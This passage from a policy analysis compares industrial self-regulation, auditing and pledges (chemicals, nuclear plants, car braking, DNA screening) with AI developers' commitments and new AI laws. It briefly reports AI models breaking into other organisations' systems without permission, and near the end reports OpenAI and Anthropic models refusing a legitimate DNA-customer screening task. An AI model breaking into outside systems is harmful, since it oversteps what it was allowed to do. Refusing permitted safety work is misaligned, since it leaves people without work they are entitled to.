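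Nash suggests that codes may work best when large, well-known companies impose them on their trading partners, since losing a customer hurts more than losing a membership. Ford and General Motors did something similar in 1999, when they told their main suppliers to get certified to ISO 14001, an international environmental standard. Ford doubted that the chemical makers' own reviews were good enough. Business customers could press AI developers in the same way, though probably less over misuse protections, which mainly benefit other people.

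### Did certified plants obey the law more often?

The ISO 14001 standard requires a plant to review its environmental practices, give people responsibility for them and plan how to correct problems. An outside auditor usually certifies the plant and returns every year. Setting this up costs from $25,000 to more than $100,000 per plant. The standard sets no limits on pollution, and a plant can keep its certificate without showing that it obeys the law.

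Potoski and Prakash, in *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance*, studied 3,709 American plants, 151 of which had certificates by the end of 2001. For each plant, they measured the share of months in 2000 and 2001 in which regulators listed it as breaking air pollution rules. To separate the effect of certification from the traits that lead a plant to want it, they estimated how likely each plant was to seek a certificate, using its size, its emissions, past inspections and its record in 1995 and 1996.

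Certified plants spent 7.7 percentage points less of their time in breach, or about 1.8 months less over two years. The average plant in the sample spent 2.7 months in breach. The estimate is imprecise, with a margin of error from about one week to three and a half months.

The result also depends on how closely regulators inspect certified plants, because plants inspected less closely will appear to break fewer rules. All nine regulators the researchers interviewed thought well of the standard. Potoski and Prakash controlled for inspections in 1995 and 1996 but not for inspections after certification. Lighter inspection is a serious possibility, since members of Responsible Care got fewer planned safety inspections. However, Prakash and Potoski later reported in *The Voluntary Environmentalists* that certified plants also pollute less on average, which lenient inspection would not explain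 as easily.

Potoski and Prakash think that the audits discourage deliberate breaches, while the management system catches breaches that happen through ignorance, but they had no direct evidence for either. The contrast with Responsible Care is puzzling, since its certification also concentrated on management practices. Perhaps a plant that chooses to pay for a certificate takes the work more seriously than a company whose association requires one. The studies also differ in method. Researchers studying Responsible Care compared companies before and after certification, which usually gives more reliable answers than comparing plants that chose a certificate with plants that did not.

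To encourage companies to look for problems, about 25 American states protected those that found and corrected their own violations, either by keeping the audit confidential or by waiving punishment. Plants in those states were not noticeably more likely to seek certification than plants elsewhere, and they spent six percentage points more of their time in violation. The protection may not have caused this, since states that are lenient in other ways may also be the ones that pass such laws.

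### What happens when the auditor works for the company

In most of these schemes the company chooses and pays its auditor, so an auditor who reports bad news may lose the customer. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested how much this matters.

The Indian state of Gujarat required heavily polluting plants to hire an outside auditor each year to measure their emissions. Researchers worked with the state's regulator to test new rules on about half of 473 plants, picked at random. They assigned each of these plants an auditor at random, instead of letting it choose, and paid the auditor a fixed fee from a central pool. Other engineers then repeated some of the measurements without warning, and in the second year auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

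Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in smoke, but repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the false readings fell just below the legal limit. The new rules made auditors about 80% less likely to pass a reading that should have failed. In response, plants cut their pollution by a modest 0.21 standard deviations on average, with most of the cut coming from the dirtiest plants.

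This is the strongest evidence in the section because chance decided which plants got the new rules. It doesn't show which change mattered most, since the researchers introduced the random assignment of auditors, the central payment and the repeat measurements together. The plants also faced a regulator that could shut them down, so an honest report had consequences. Engineers can measure smoke with a probe in a chimney, but there is no agreed way to measure how well an AI developer prevents misuse. Auditors would have to rely more on judgement, which probably makes it easier for them to please the client.

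### How nuclear operators inspect each other

The nuclear power industry is the usual example of self-regulation that works. After a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down in March 1979, American operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) before the end of the year to inspect their plants. The title of Joseph Rees's history of INPO, *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), refers to the operators' belief that another accident anywhere could put them all out of business.

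Roughly every two years, INPO sends each plant a team that includes engineers on loan from other operators. These engineers know what a well-run control room looks like, and they watch people at work as well as reading the manuals. INPO then grades the plant from 1, the best, to 5. It keeps the grades from the public but shows them to the chief executives of all the operators at a yearly meeting, where a bad grade is embarrassing. A bad grade is also expensive, because the operators' jointly owned insurer considers it when setting premiums.

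INPO has the backing of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, a federal agency that can close a plant. INPO had criticised the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years, but embarrassment in front of other executives was not enough to bring much change. In March 1987 the commission shut the plant after learning that operators had slept on duty. INPO then pressed the owner's board to act, and the company's top executives left.

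It is hard to say how much safer INPO made the industry. Emergency shutdowns became much rarer over the following two decades, but the commission also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, and every American operator joined INPO, so there is no comparison group.

AI developers share some of the conditions that helped INPO. Only a few companies build the most capable models, and a disaster at one could turn the public against all of them. But the differences are larger. American power companies mostly sold electricity in separate territories, so an engineer who toured another company's plant learned little that could be used to take its customers. An OpenAI engineer who inspected Anthropic could learn what its next model will do. Nuclear operators also need a licence, which the Nuclear Regulatory Commission can suspend, and no American agency has similar power over AI developers.

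Insurance might help make companies keep their promises. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, argues that insurers can act as private regulators because they can refuse cover, charge careless clients more and make safety measures a condition of the policy. However, an insured company may take less care because someone else pays for the damage. Insurers have also at times charged too little to win customers, or encouraged box-ticking. Trout thinks the best arrangement would be one specialised insurer, ideally owned by its clients as in the nuclear industry, that covers a few major developers against catastrophes. He does not expect this to happen unless a government requires it. Trout works for a company that insures AI risks, though it did not fund the research.

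### What the White House accord asks of developers

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed in September 2026, gives outside checking a larger role than any earlier joint pledge did. According to Mascellino, developers of the most advanced models agreed to four layers of checks.

1. Internal controls track what a model can do, and whether it behaves as intended, both in training and in use. They cover cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and are also meant to keep models from breaking into other systems.
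2. A team inside the company checks that the controls work and that someone fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company deals with the problems.

The promise about models breaking into other systems followed a series of accidents. Anthropic had reported four cases in which its models entered other organisations' systems without permission, and OpenAI and Meta had disclosed incidents of their own. The promises address customer misuse mainly by requiring controls to track biological, chemical and cyber risks.

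The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. They accepted that it might eventually make sense to turn the measures into law, but committed to them either way.

Supporters can point to progress over the Seoul commitments of 2024, which let a company comply by explaining that no outsider checks its work. The auditors also have a better task than chemical auditors had, because they ask whether a control works rather than whether it exists. That standard is harder to meet, provided that the auditor tests the control and does not just read about it. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, calls the accord "in many ways a positive step" towards a standard for self-regulation, but notes that other questions about governing advanced AI remain open. Londono writes for the Cato Institute, a think tank that generally prefers private solutions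 to government ones.

Critics note that a company faces no official penalty for breaking its word. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Duball reports that Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, argued that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the danger. A negative audit could still embarrass a company if it became known, but the findings go to a committee of the company's own directors, and Mascellino mentions no duty to publish them or show them to the other signatories. INPO, by contrast, shows each chief executive's grade to the others.

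The committee may also be weak. At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg is chief executive and chair of the board, and he holds a majority of shareholder votes, so he can vote out directors who overrule him.

### Who counts as independent?

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, argues that the accord leaves a large gap by not defining who may carry out an assessment, what independence means or how an assessor should handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore keep the same promise with very different checks. One might hire a firm that helped design the controls under review, or agree with its assessor to leave out the biggest risks. Customers would still hear that an outsider had approved the system.

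Desai wants minimum qualifications for assessors, published methods, disclosure of commercial ties and a second body that reviews the assessors' work. The article discloses that she runs Schellman, which sells accredited assessments of AI systems. Stricter qualifications would bring business to companies like hers and keep some competitors out. That is a reason to be careful with her remedies, but the Indian experiment measured the same problem she describes.

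The accord's layers closely resemble the internal controls, internal auditors, outside auditor and board committee that check an American company's accounts. That system also relied on the auditors' professional standards until Enron collapsed in 2001. Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, had approved the company's books while earning large consulting fees from it. Congress responded in 2002 with a law that barred auditors from selling most consulting services to the companies they audit, gave the board committee the job of hiring them and created a body to inspect their work. The accord has no comparable rules.

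Desai's remedies would supply some of them, and her review body would do a similar job to the engineers who repeated the measurements in Gujarat. But she would let the developer choose and pay its assessor, and disclosing that commercial tie would not remove it. The six signatories could go further without any new law by paying into a common fund that assigns assessors, much as the researchers in Gujarat did. They could settle the details at the meetings they have already agreed to hold. Each would have to accept an assessor it had not picked, which is probably why none has proposed it.

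### What assessors can see

An assessor can learn only what the company's access allows. With a customer's access, the assessor can send a model dangerous requests and count how many it refuses. To find out what the model could do for someone who got past its safeguards, the assessor needs a version without them. Checking how well the company guards its model weights, or how its staff use unreleased models, requires going inside the company to read logs and interview people.

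Outsiders still see little of companies' safety testing in 2026. The Future of Life Institute found in its July index that almost no company had its safety tests reviewed by anyone truly independent. Government bodies probably see more than private assessors. Newsday (2026) reported that President Trump's June order lets officials examine the most advanced models for national security risks for up to a month before release. Developers may decline to take part, though, and Fortune reported that the resulting framework is private, so the public cannot learn what officials tested or what would have counted as failing.

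Developers have serious reasons to limit access. Each outsider who can reach the model weights gives thieves another person to target. A detailed report on how a filter fails also shows people how to get past it. Assessors may work for several rivals, so a developer has to trust them not to share its methods. Potoski and Prakash note that companies hesitate to commission audits when regulators might punish them for what the auditor finds. A report showing that a developer knew about a flaw would also help anyone suing it. Duball reports that OpenAI already faces a class action over its models' break-in at Hugging Face.

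Most of these reasons support restricting who reads a report more strongly than restricting what the assessor sees. INPO's inspectors see the whole plant and publish nothing. Detailed findings from the extra inspections of chemical distributors went only to the manufacturers that relied on them. A developer could similarly let an assessor examine everything on its own premises, give the full report to a government agency and publish a short statement of what the assessor tested, what it left out and whether the controls passed. Theft of weights is the exception because access itself creates the risk, but an assessor does not need to take a copy away.

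Technical tools could reduce the need to trust companies. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) rates twenty methods of monitoring AI models in use, verifying claims about them or enforcing limits. Fifteen of them use technology that major providers already run. But they work only if the company running the model cooperates. A dishonest company could, for example, tell customers or inspectors it was running one model while running another. The ratings are mostly one researcher's judgement, though a second person re-rated seven of the methods and agreed exactly on five.

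A developer can also change its safeguards the day after an inspection. A chemical plant takes months to rebuild, but a company can loosen a filter in minutes, so a test result from March may no longer apply in April. Desai mentions a new certificate for AI agents that requires fresh tests every quarter. That is far more often than INPO's two-year cycle, but a company could still run a weaker filter for up to three months between tests.

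## Does the threat of law bring the laggards along?

The threat of regulation might persuade companies to improve when reputation and inspection do not, since a company that cares little about its reputation may still care about a law. If legislators look ready to act, competitors have a shared reason to improve before a stricter rule arrives. But an industry that improves to avoid a law has no reason to do more than it must to avoid it.

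### Doing just enough to prevent a law

People who want a new law have to learn about the problem, organise and outlast the industry's lobbyists. *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) models how this burden affects pollution control. In the model, companies first choose how much pollution to cut, and the public then decides whether to campaign for a law. If it does, both sides lobby, and the result sets the standard. Companies that look ahead can cut just enough at the start that a campaign isn't worth the effort.

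Suppose, using made-up numbers, that a law would set protection at level 8 on a scale of 10. The public values a level s at 20s − s², so each extra step is worth less than the one before. Level 8 is worth 96 and level 4 is worth 64. If companies reach level 4 on their own, a law adds only 32, and nobody will campaign for it if a campaign costs 32 or more.

| Cost of a campaign | Voluntary level that just prevents it | Level the law would set |
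|---|---|---|
| 96 or more | 0 | 8 |
| 60 | 2 | 8 |
| 32 | 4 | 8 |
| 12 | 6 | 8 |
| 0 | 8 | 8 |

The model predicts that companies will do more voluntarily as a law becomes easier to win, but that the voluntary standard will stay below the legal one unless campaigning costs nothing. The weaker standard need not leave the public worse off. If a campaign costs 32, people end up with 64 under either standard, because a law worth 96 to them would have cost 32 to get, and companies keep the whole saving from avoiding the law.

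Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett checked the first prediction against the federal register of toxic emissions. Companies cut their emissions faster in states where more people belonged to conservation groups, which should make a campaign easier to organise. Members of such groups may also complain to plants directly or vote for tougher enforcement of existing laws, so the faster cuts may have had causes other than the threat of new laws.

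The example treats the industry as a single decision-maker. Among real competitors, avoiding a law benefits every developer, as public trust does, including laggards that left the work to others. A laggard will respond to the threat only if it believes its own conduct could bring on the law, or if the law would burden it more than it would burden its rivals.

### Promises made under threat

A company may sign a promise because it wants to satisfy officials, then do little to keep it. Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, studied American industrial plants subject to the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003 to learn when companies keep such promises. Some of these plants had committed to check themselves for violations under a federal programme that lowers fines for companies that report their own violations.

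Plants were more likely to keep their promises when inspectors closely watched them and their competitors, and less likely when they had promised under an explicit threat of punishment. Plants with a poor record of obeying the law were also less likely to keep their promises, so the promises had the least effect on the plants that most needed to change.

The model leaves out this problem because it assumes that companies deliver the level they choose. A company that makes a promise to escape a particular penalty has what it wanted as soon as officials accept the promise. Short and Toffel think that heavy-handed threats can also weaken managers' own sense that they ought to comply. Regular inspection seems to work differently, since it continues after a company signs its commitment and covers rivals too. Short and Toffel conclude that self-regulation can add to ordinary enforcement but cannot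 replace it.

### Early and late joiners

American electric utilities provide a test in which the threat of law was explicit. In 1993 President Bill Clinton promised to return the country's greenhouse gas emissions to their 1990 level by 2000, and his officials were considering limits with tradable permits. Utilities produced about 40% of the country's carbon dioxide. Their trade associations joined the Department of Energy in a programme called Climate Challenge. Each participating utility set its own target for 2000, faced no penalty for missing it, and could leave at any time. The department said an effective voluntary effort "may negate the need for legislation or regulation".

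*Voluntary Agreements to Improve Environmental Quality* (Delmas and Montes-Sancho, 2009) covers 132 utilities, of which 62 joined a voluntary agreement at an official ceremony in March 1995, 21 joined later and 49 stayed out. The early joiners had more to fear from a law. Their states' members of Congress voted for environmental measures more often, and they spent more on dealings with regulators. They were also more likely to belong to the main trade association and to be among the biggest sellers in their state, and they had already invested more in pollution controls. The late joiners had invested less in these controls than the utilities that never joined, which looks like adverse selection.

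Participants as a group did not have significantly lower emissions per unit of electricity than utilities that stayed out. Early joiners did, but late joiners were no better than the non-participants. The size of the early joiners' advantage is unclear. Delmas and Montes-Sancho put their relative reduction at 14.1%, but their worked example has an early joiner going from 0.69 to 0.204 tons per megawatt-hour, a fall of about 70%. They also compare emission rates during the programme without adjusting for each utility's earlier rate, so some of the advantage may predate the programme.

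Late joiners could sign and do little because few people were watching them. Nine months after the ceremony, a campaigning group had put Virginia Power on a list of the worst polluters, partly for not taking part, so staying out could bring bad publicity. In October 1996 the department announced that participants had pledged almost half of the cuts the country had promised. Delmas and Montes-Sancho suggest that after this, a late joiner could expect nobody to notice if it signed and did little. The leaders had reason to tolerate this, since the programme needed wide membership to look like an alternative to a law.

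The AI pledges show a similar gap. The first companies to accept the White House commitments scored higher than those that joined later, and they too may already have been ahead.

### How automatic braking became standard

Automatic emergency braking detects an imminent crash with cameras, radar or lasers and brakes if the driver does not. In September 2015, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car-safety agency, and the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a nonprofit funded by insurers, persuaded ten carmakers to promise the technology. Consumer groups petitioned NHTSA in January 2016 to make it compulsory, but the agency preferred a voluntary approach and later denied the petition. Ten more carmakers joined the pledge in March 2016. The twenty companies sold more than 99% of new cars in the United States.

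The twenty automakers agreed to fit automatic emergency brakes to at least 95% of their light vehicles, those rated at up to 8,500 pounds, by the production year starting in September 2022. They had three more years for vehicles rated between 8,501 and 10,000 pounds, such as large pickups. Each company reported its percentage annually. NHTSA's first progress report listed the results by company, as did IIHS's later *10 automakers fulfill automatic emergency braking pledge ahead of schedule* (2020) and *Automakers fulfill autobrake pledge for light-duty vehicles* (2023). The table shows the share of light vehicles with the brakes at eight of the twenty companies, for production years ending in August.

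| Company | 2017 | 2019 | 2020 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mercedes-Benz | 96% | 99% | 97% | 97% | 100% |
| Toyota | 56% | 92% | 97% | over 95% | over 95% |
| Ford | 2% | 65% | 91% | 98% | 98% |
| Kia | 5% | 59% | 75% | 94% | 100% |
| General Motors | 20% | 29% | 47% | 73% | 98% |
| Porsche | 0% | 38% | 55% | 70% | 96% |
| Fiat Chrysler (now Stellantis) | 6% | 10% | 14% | 96% | 96% |
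| Jaguar Land Rover | 0% | 0% | 0% | 75% | 99% |

Luxury brands led at first, and Toyota was well ahead of other mass-market companies. A company that started slowly could still catch up quickly. Ford went from 2% to 91% in three years, while General Motors, which began ahead of Ford, reached only 47%. In 2020 ten companies had passed the target and five were still below half. Three years later all twenty had met it. Stellantis rose from 43% in 2021 to more than 95% in 2022, according to IIHS's *Three more automakers fulfill pledge to make autobrake nearly universal* (2022).

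Jaguar Land Rover's zeros are partly due to missing reports. The magazine Consumer Reports found the brakes standard on all of its 2021 models, but the company had not reported that they met the pledge's performance requirements. The other percentages are also self-reported, though a buyer or a journalist can easily check whether a car has the equipment.

### What the brakes achieved

Automatic emergency brakes reduce crashes. MITRE, a nonprofit research organisation, runs a partnership in which carmakers and NHTSA pool their data. MITRE's *A Study on Real-world Effectiveness of Model Year 2015–2023 Advanced Driver Assistance* combined equipment records for 98 million vehicles with police reports on 21.2 million crashes. MITRE (2025) found that cars with the brakes ran into the vehicle in front 49% less often, and that the reduction grew from 46% for 2015–2017 models to 52% for 2021–2023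 models. MITRE's *Largest Automatic Emergency Braking Study Finds Systems Improving Over Time* reports that versions that also detect pedestrians reduced crashes with people on foot, cyclists and other non-motorists by only 9%.

The pledge's contribution to this is harder to measure. Almost every carmaker signed, so there is no comparison group, and some companies would have fitted the brakes anyway. IIHS estimated in 2017 that the pledge would prevent 28,000 crashes by 2025, and by 2020 it had raised the figure to 42,000. Any such estimate depends on a guess about how fast the brakes would have spread without the pledge, and IIHS helped broker the pledge it was assessing.

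Public safety ratings probably did much to spread automatic braking. IIHS crash-tests cars and gives awards that carmakers use in their advertising, and it added braking to the requirements. Consumer Reports gives a car extra points for brakes that detect pedestrians or work at highway speed, and a car needs both to become one of its top picks. A carmaker that fitted better brakes could therefore win customers for itself, a benefit it would not get from sharing in the industry's good reputation. The brakes also benefit buyers directly by protecting the people inside the car.

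The ratings also got tougher while the pledge stayed the same. To meet the pledge, a system had to slow the car by at least 10 mph in one of two tests, run at 12 and 25 mph, or by 5 mph in both. In 2024 IIHS replaced the test the pledge relied on with a higher-speed one that added a motorcycle and a lorry trailer to the car as targets. Many current systems far exceed the pledge's minimum, according to IIHS's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026).

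The pledge set no separate target for heavier vehicles, so a carmaker could count them together with its cars. In 2023 General Motors met the combined 95% target with the brakes on just 6% of its heavier vehicles. Stellantis, the last of the twenty carmakers to finish, fitted the brakes to all of its heavier vehicles in the production year that ended in August 2026.

### Why a federal rule followed

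Congress ordered NHTSA to write a braking rule in the infrastructure act of November 2021, despite the carmakers' pledge, mainly because the pledge set such a low standard for braking. The agency proposed the rule in May 2023, three months before the carmakers' deadline for light vehicles, and finished it in spring 2024. It requires a car to avoid hitting the vehicle in front at speeds up to 62 mph and to detect pedestrians in daylight and in the dark. NHTSA expected the rule to save at least 360 lives a year, according to FleetOwner's *NHTSA finalizes new safety rule* (2024).

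The gap between slowing a car by 10 mph and stopping it from 62 mph fits the model's second prediction well. The first prediction is harder to see in the yearly figures. Stellantis made its large increase in the months around the act, but carmakers plan equipment well ahead, so the pledge's deadline is the more likely cause. Perhaps the threat of law had its effect earlier, by persuading twenty companies to sign the pledge.

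The rule itself may now be delayed. In November 2024 NHTSA granted carmakers some small changes and refused others (*Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles*, Federal Register, 2024). A court case and a freeze on new rules under President Trump then left carmakers unsure when the rule would apply and in what form (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*, 2026). On 24 November 2026 the agency proposed moving the deadline for large carmakers from September 2029 to September 2031. The proposal is not final, and the public has 60 days to comment.

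NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* attributes the proposed delay to the trouble 2025 models still have avoiding collisions at high speed and in poor light. Perez (2026), in *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars*, reports that the campaign group Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety called the delay unnecessary. If the proposal goes through, the pledge will have put modest automatic braking systems on nearly every new car eight years before the law requires better ones.

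### What the new AI laws require

AI developers now face laws that cover much of what they had promised. Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 53 in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main duties apply to companies that earn more than $500 million a year and train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, a scale only very large projects reach. These companies must publish and follow a safety framework that explains how they set thresholds for catastrophic risk, reduce that risk, protect unreleased model weights and use outside assessors.

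The company must also publish a report with each new frontier model and tell the state about serious safety incidents. The law protects employees who act as whistleblowers. It does not set the thresholds, and a company may change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. But a company that ignores its own framework, or misleads the public about catastrophic risks, now breaks the law. That makes symbolic adoption riskier than it was under the Seoul commitments.

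New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 would have barred companies from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after agreeing on a rewrite that followed California's text, dropped the ban and cut the fines.

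The European Union's AI Act has applied since August 2025 to general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. The EU's code of practice gives developers a way to show they comply. Its three chapters cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The third is only for the most powerful models, which the Act presumes to carry "systemic risk" if their training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Signatories to that chapter must assess four risks in particular: chemical, biological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of human control.

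| | California | New York | EU safety chapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Published | Published | Sent to the EU's AI Office, with a public summary where necessary |
| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Outside assessors | Company describes how it uses them | Company describes how it uses them | Required, with exceptions |
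| Highest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The fines differ greatly relative to revenue. A $1 million fine is 0.2% of yearly revenue for the smallest company that California's main duties cover, while a developer with yearly revenue of $10 billion could owe $300 million, or 3%, in Europe. The European code is the only one of the three that restricts release. Its signatories may release a model only if they judge the risks acceptable, though they write the criteria themselves.

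By August 2025 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI and Cohere had signed the whole code, along with some smaller companies. xAI signed only the safety chapter and objected to the rest. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. None of the leading Chinese developers had signed. Companies that did not sign were still bound by the Act, which applies to anyone who offers such a model in Europe, but they had to prove their compliance in some other way.

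### Fuller frameworks, and Mistral in last place

The Future of Life Institute reported in its July 2026 index that five developers had published or updated fuller safety frameworks as legal deadlines neared. The model predicts this response, and the timing makes it better evidence than most. Voluntary deadlines had been less effective, since many companies missed the one agreed at Seoul.

The same index ranked Mistral, a French company, last of nine. Mistral signed the entire European code but still had no published framework in June 2026. Meta, which refused to sign, came fourth.

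Mistral's ranking weakens the case for legal pressure less than it first seems to. The institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June, two months before the European Commission gained the power to fine developers of these models. The code also lets a company send its framework to regulators and publish at most a summary, so Mistral could have been meeting its duties without the graders knowing. Mistral's revenue was also probably too low for California's publishing requirement to apply. If so, no law in force required it to publish a full framework, though its larger American rivals had to.

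A revenue threshold spares small companies the paperwork, but it also exempts a developer that has few customers and a powerful model, which is a real weakness in the laws. People can misuse that model even if the developer sells little, especially if it publishes the weights. The threat of law seems to have brought along companies large enough to be covered, several of which already had frameworks.

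The laws have also had little effect on safeguards they leave out. California and New York require a company to follow its framework but do not require the framework to include a promise to pause. Companies wrote more about their safeguards as the law came to require it, but in the same period four leading developers weakened or dropped their promises to pause. Competition probably explains why they backed away from these promises better than any calculation about legislators, but the legal threat did not prevent it.

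### Federal tests and federal bills

The US government relies on persuasion. In August 2026, large developers accepted a voluntary, private testing framework that lets officials examine a model for up to a month before release.

Smaller developers have complained about the arrangement. Secrecy alone puts them at a disadvantage, because a company outside the talks cannot read the terms its largest competitors accepted and so cannot easily copy them. A month's wait would also hurt a company with only one model to sell more than it would hurt Google. A private agreement creates little of the outside pressure on participants that helped with car brakes, because nobody can publish a yearly table of who took part and how they did.

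A binding federal law is still uncertain. Members of Congress had put forward three major proposals by 4 December 2026, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), and none had become law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up tests of frontier models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stricter state laws.

- Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards.
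- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models do unintended harm to third parties. Most of its measures would start only after 18 months. It has one Republican backer.

In the model's terms, a federal law is still hard to win, so companies are likely to do much less than the strictest of these bills would demand. The September 2026 accord fits that expectation. Its signatories accepted internal controls and outside auditors, but not government approval or penalties.

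Anthropic and OpenAI have both asked for rules that would bind everyone, whereas the companies in Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett's model only want to avoid rules. Delmas and Montes-Sancho explain that a company that has already paid for a safeguard may gain from a law that makes its rivals pay too. Some of the chemical companies behind Responsible Care seem to have hoped for a similar effect from their code. A developer that already has the safeguard will support a law that matches what it does and resist one that requires more. This may lead to a law like New York's, which after its rewrite requires roughly what the largest developers had already promised.

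## What happened when DNA suppliers and online platforms agreed to screen out misuse?

Like AI developers, companies that make DNA to order and platforms that host other people's pictures and videos face a danger that comes from their customers, whereas in the chemical, nuclear and car industries it came from a company's own plant or product. A company can prevent misuse only by turning someone away, which loses the sale, and that person may then find a rival that will accept them. DNA suppliers and hosting platforms both set up voluntary screening years before the first AI pledges.

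### How suppliers check a DNA order

A biologist who needs a gene can send its sequence to a supplier, which builds the molecule and mails it. Most orders are for harmless work such as vaccines and medical tests. But in 2002, researchers in New York built a working poliovirus from synthetic DNA, so a supplier could in principle sell someone the starting material for a dangerous germ.

A careful supplier checks both the order and the customer. Software compares the ordered DNA sequence with databases of regulated viruses, bacteria and toxins. If it finds a close match, an expert decides whether to accept the order, reject it or ask for more information. Staff also confirm that the customer works at a real institution, check sanctions lists for the customer's name and ask what the DNA is for. Vaccine researchers have good reasons to order parts of dangerous germs, so a supplier that refused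 every match would lose legitimate customers.

### How rivals settled on a standard

*The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces the industry's code to legal fears and bad publicity. In 2004 Congress made it a crime, punishable by up to life in prison, to make the smallpox virus without permission. The law defined the virus so broadly that suppliers worried they might break it by filling an ordinary order. In June 2006 a Guardian reporter had a short, harmless piece of smallpox DNA delivered to a house in London. That summer seven companies formed a consortium, partly to lobby for sensible regulation, but it relied on volunteers and eventually became inactive.

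In 2009 DNA suppliers disagreed about how strictly to screen orders. A group of German suppliers wanted a code that required human experts to examine suspicious orders, which was expensive at a time when DNA prices were falling. Two of the largest manufacturers, GeneArt and DNA2.0, instead proposed an automatic check against a continually updated list of worrying sequences. This was faster and cheaper but less thorough, and critics said many companies already did better. The two companies withdrew the plan by September. In November they joined Blue Heron, GenScript and Integrated DNA Technologies in founding the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC), whose protocol required human review much as the German code did.

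The stricter standard won, though the companies were not acting on reputation alone. The US government had been working on its own guidance since 2007 and published a draft eight days after the IGSC's launch. The final version, published in 2010, was voluntary, and some in the industry thought it less demanding than what they already did.

### Who joined the consortium

The five companies that founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC) said they had about 80% of the world's gene-making capacity (IGSC, *World's Top Gene Synthesis Companies Establish Tough Biosecurity Screening Protocol*). The consortium had 23 members by 2022 and 36 by 2026, but the usual estimate of its share is still about 80%. Perhaps new suppliers outside the consortium grew as fast as it did, or perhaps nobody has measured the share carefully. *Security Screening in Synthetic DNA Synthesis* (2022), from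 the American research consortium EBRC, reports that the percentage of DNA that suppliers screen is unknown.

The consortium (IGSC) has attracted a much smaller share of companies than of capacity. *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026), published by the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, counts roughly 200 suppliers of gene-length DNA. Even if every IGSC member were among them, more than four-fifths of the suppliers would be outside the consortium. Some nonmembers screen anyway, but the pattern resembles that of Responsible Care, which also drew in the large companies. Small suppliers can join the IGSC, but those earning less than $5 million a year from gene synthesis do not get a vote.

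Consortium members get some benefits that outsiders do not. Kane and Parker (2024) interviewed suppliers for *Screening State of Play* and found that members valued the shared database of dangerous sequences, the system for reporting suspicious orders and the exchange of advice. These save each company work it would otherwise do alone.

EBRC notes that the IGSC tests whether applicants can screen but does not retest them later. In *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids*, Berman (2026) finds no formal way to hold members accountable, though many are large companies that care about their reputations.

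### What screening costs as DNA gets cheaper

DNA that cost researchers $300,000 in 2002 costs less than $1,000 today, by IFP's estimate. A supplier therefore has less income from each order to pay for checking it. Acelas, Palya and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AI-assisted customer verification for synthetic nucleic acid screening*, cite these costs for gene-length orders:

| Type of order | Checking the sequence | Checking the customer |
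|---|---|---|
| Average order | £0.10 | £0.95 |
| Order that the software has flagged | £0.53 | £73 |

A typical gene costs the customer $70 to $210, so checking the buyer of a flagged sequence can cost the supplier everything it earns from the sale. Screening software costs almost nothing by comparison, and several organisations give it away.

AI could lower the cost of checking customers. Acelas and colleagues tested it on 41 researchers' profiles, each paired with an imaginary order. A person working with AI could do the check for $1.18 per customer, against $14.04 for a person alone, and the best model was about as accurate as the human experts. These costs leave out later correspondence with the customer. The sample was small, and one member of the team works for a company that makes screening software. The team also had to exclude several OpenAI and Anthropic models, which often refused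 the task because it involved dangerous germs, so the AI developers' protections against misuse hindered screening meant to prevent the misuse of DNA.

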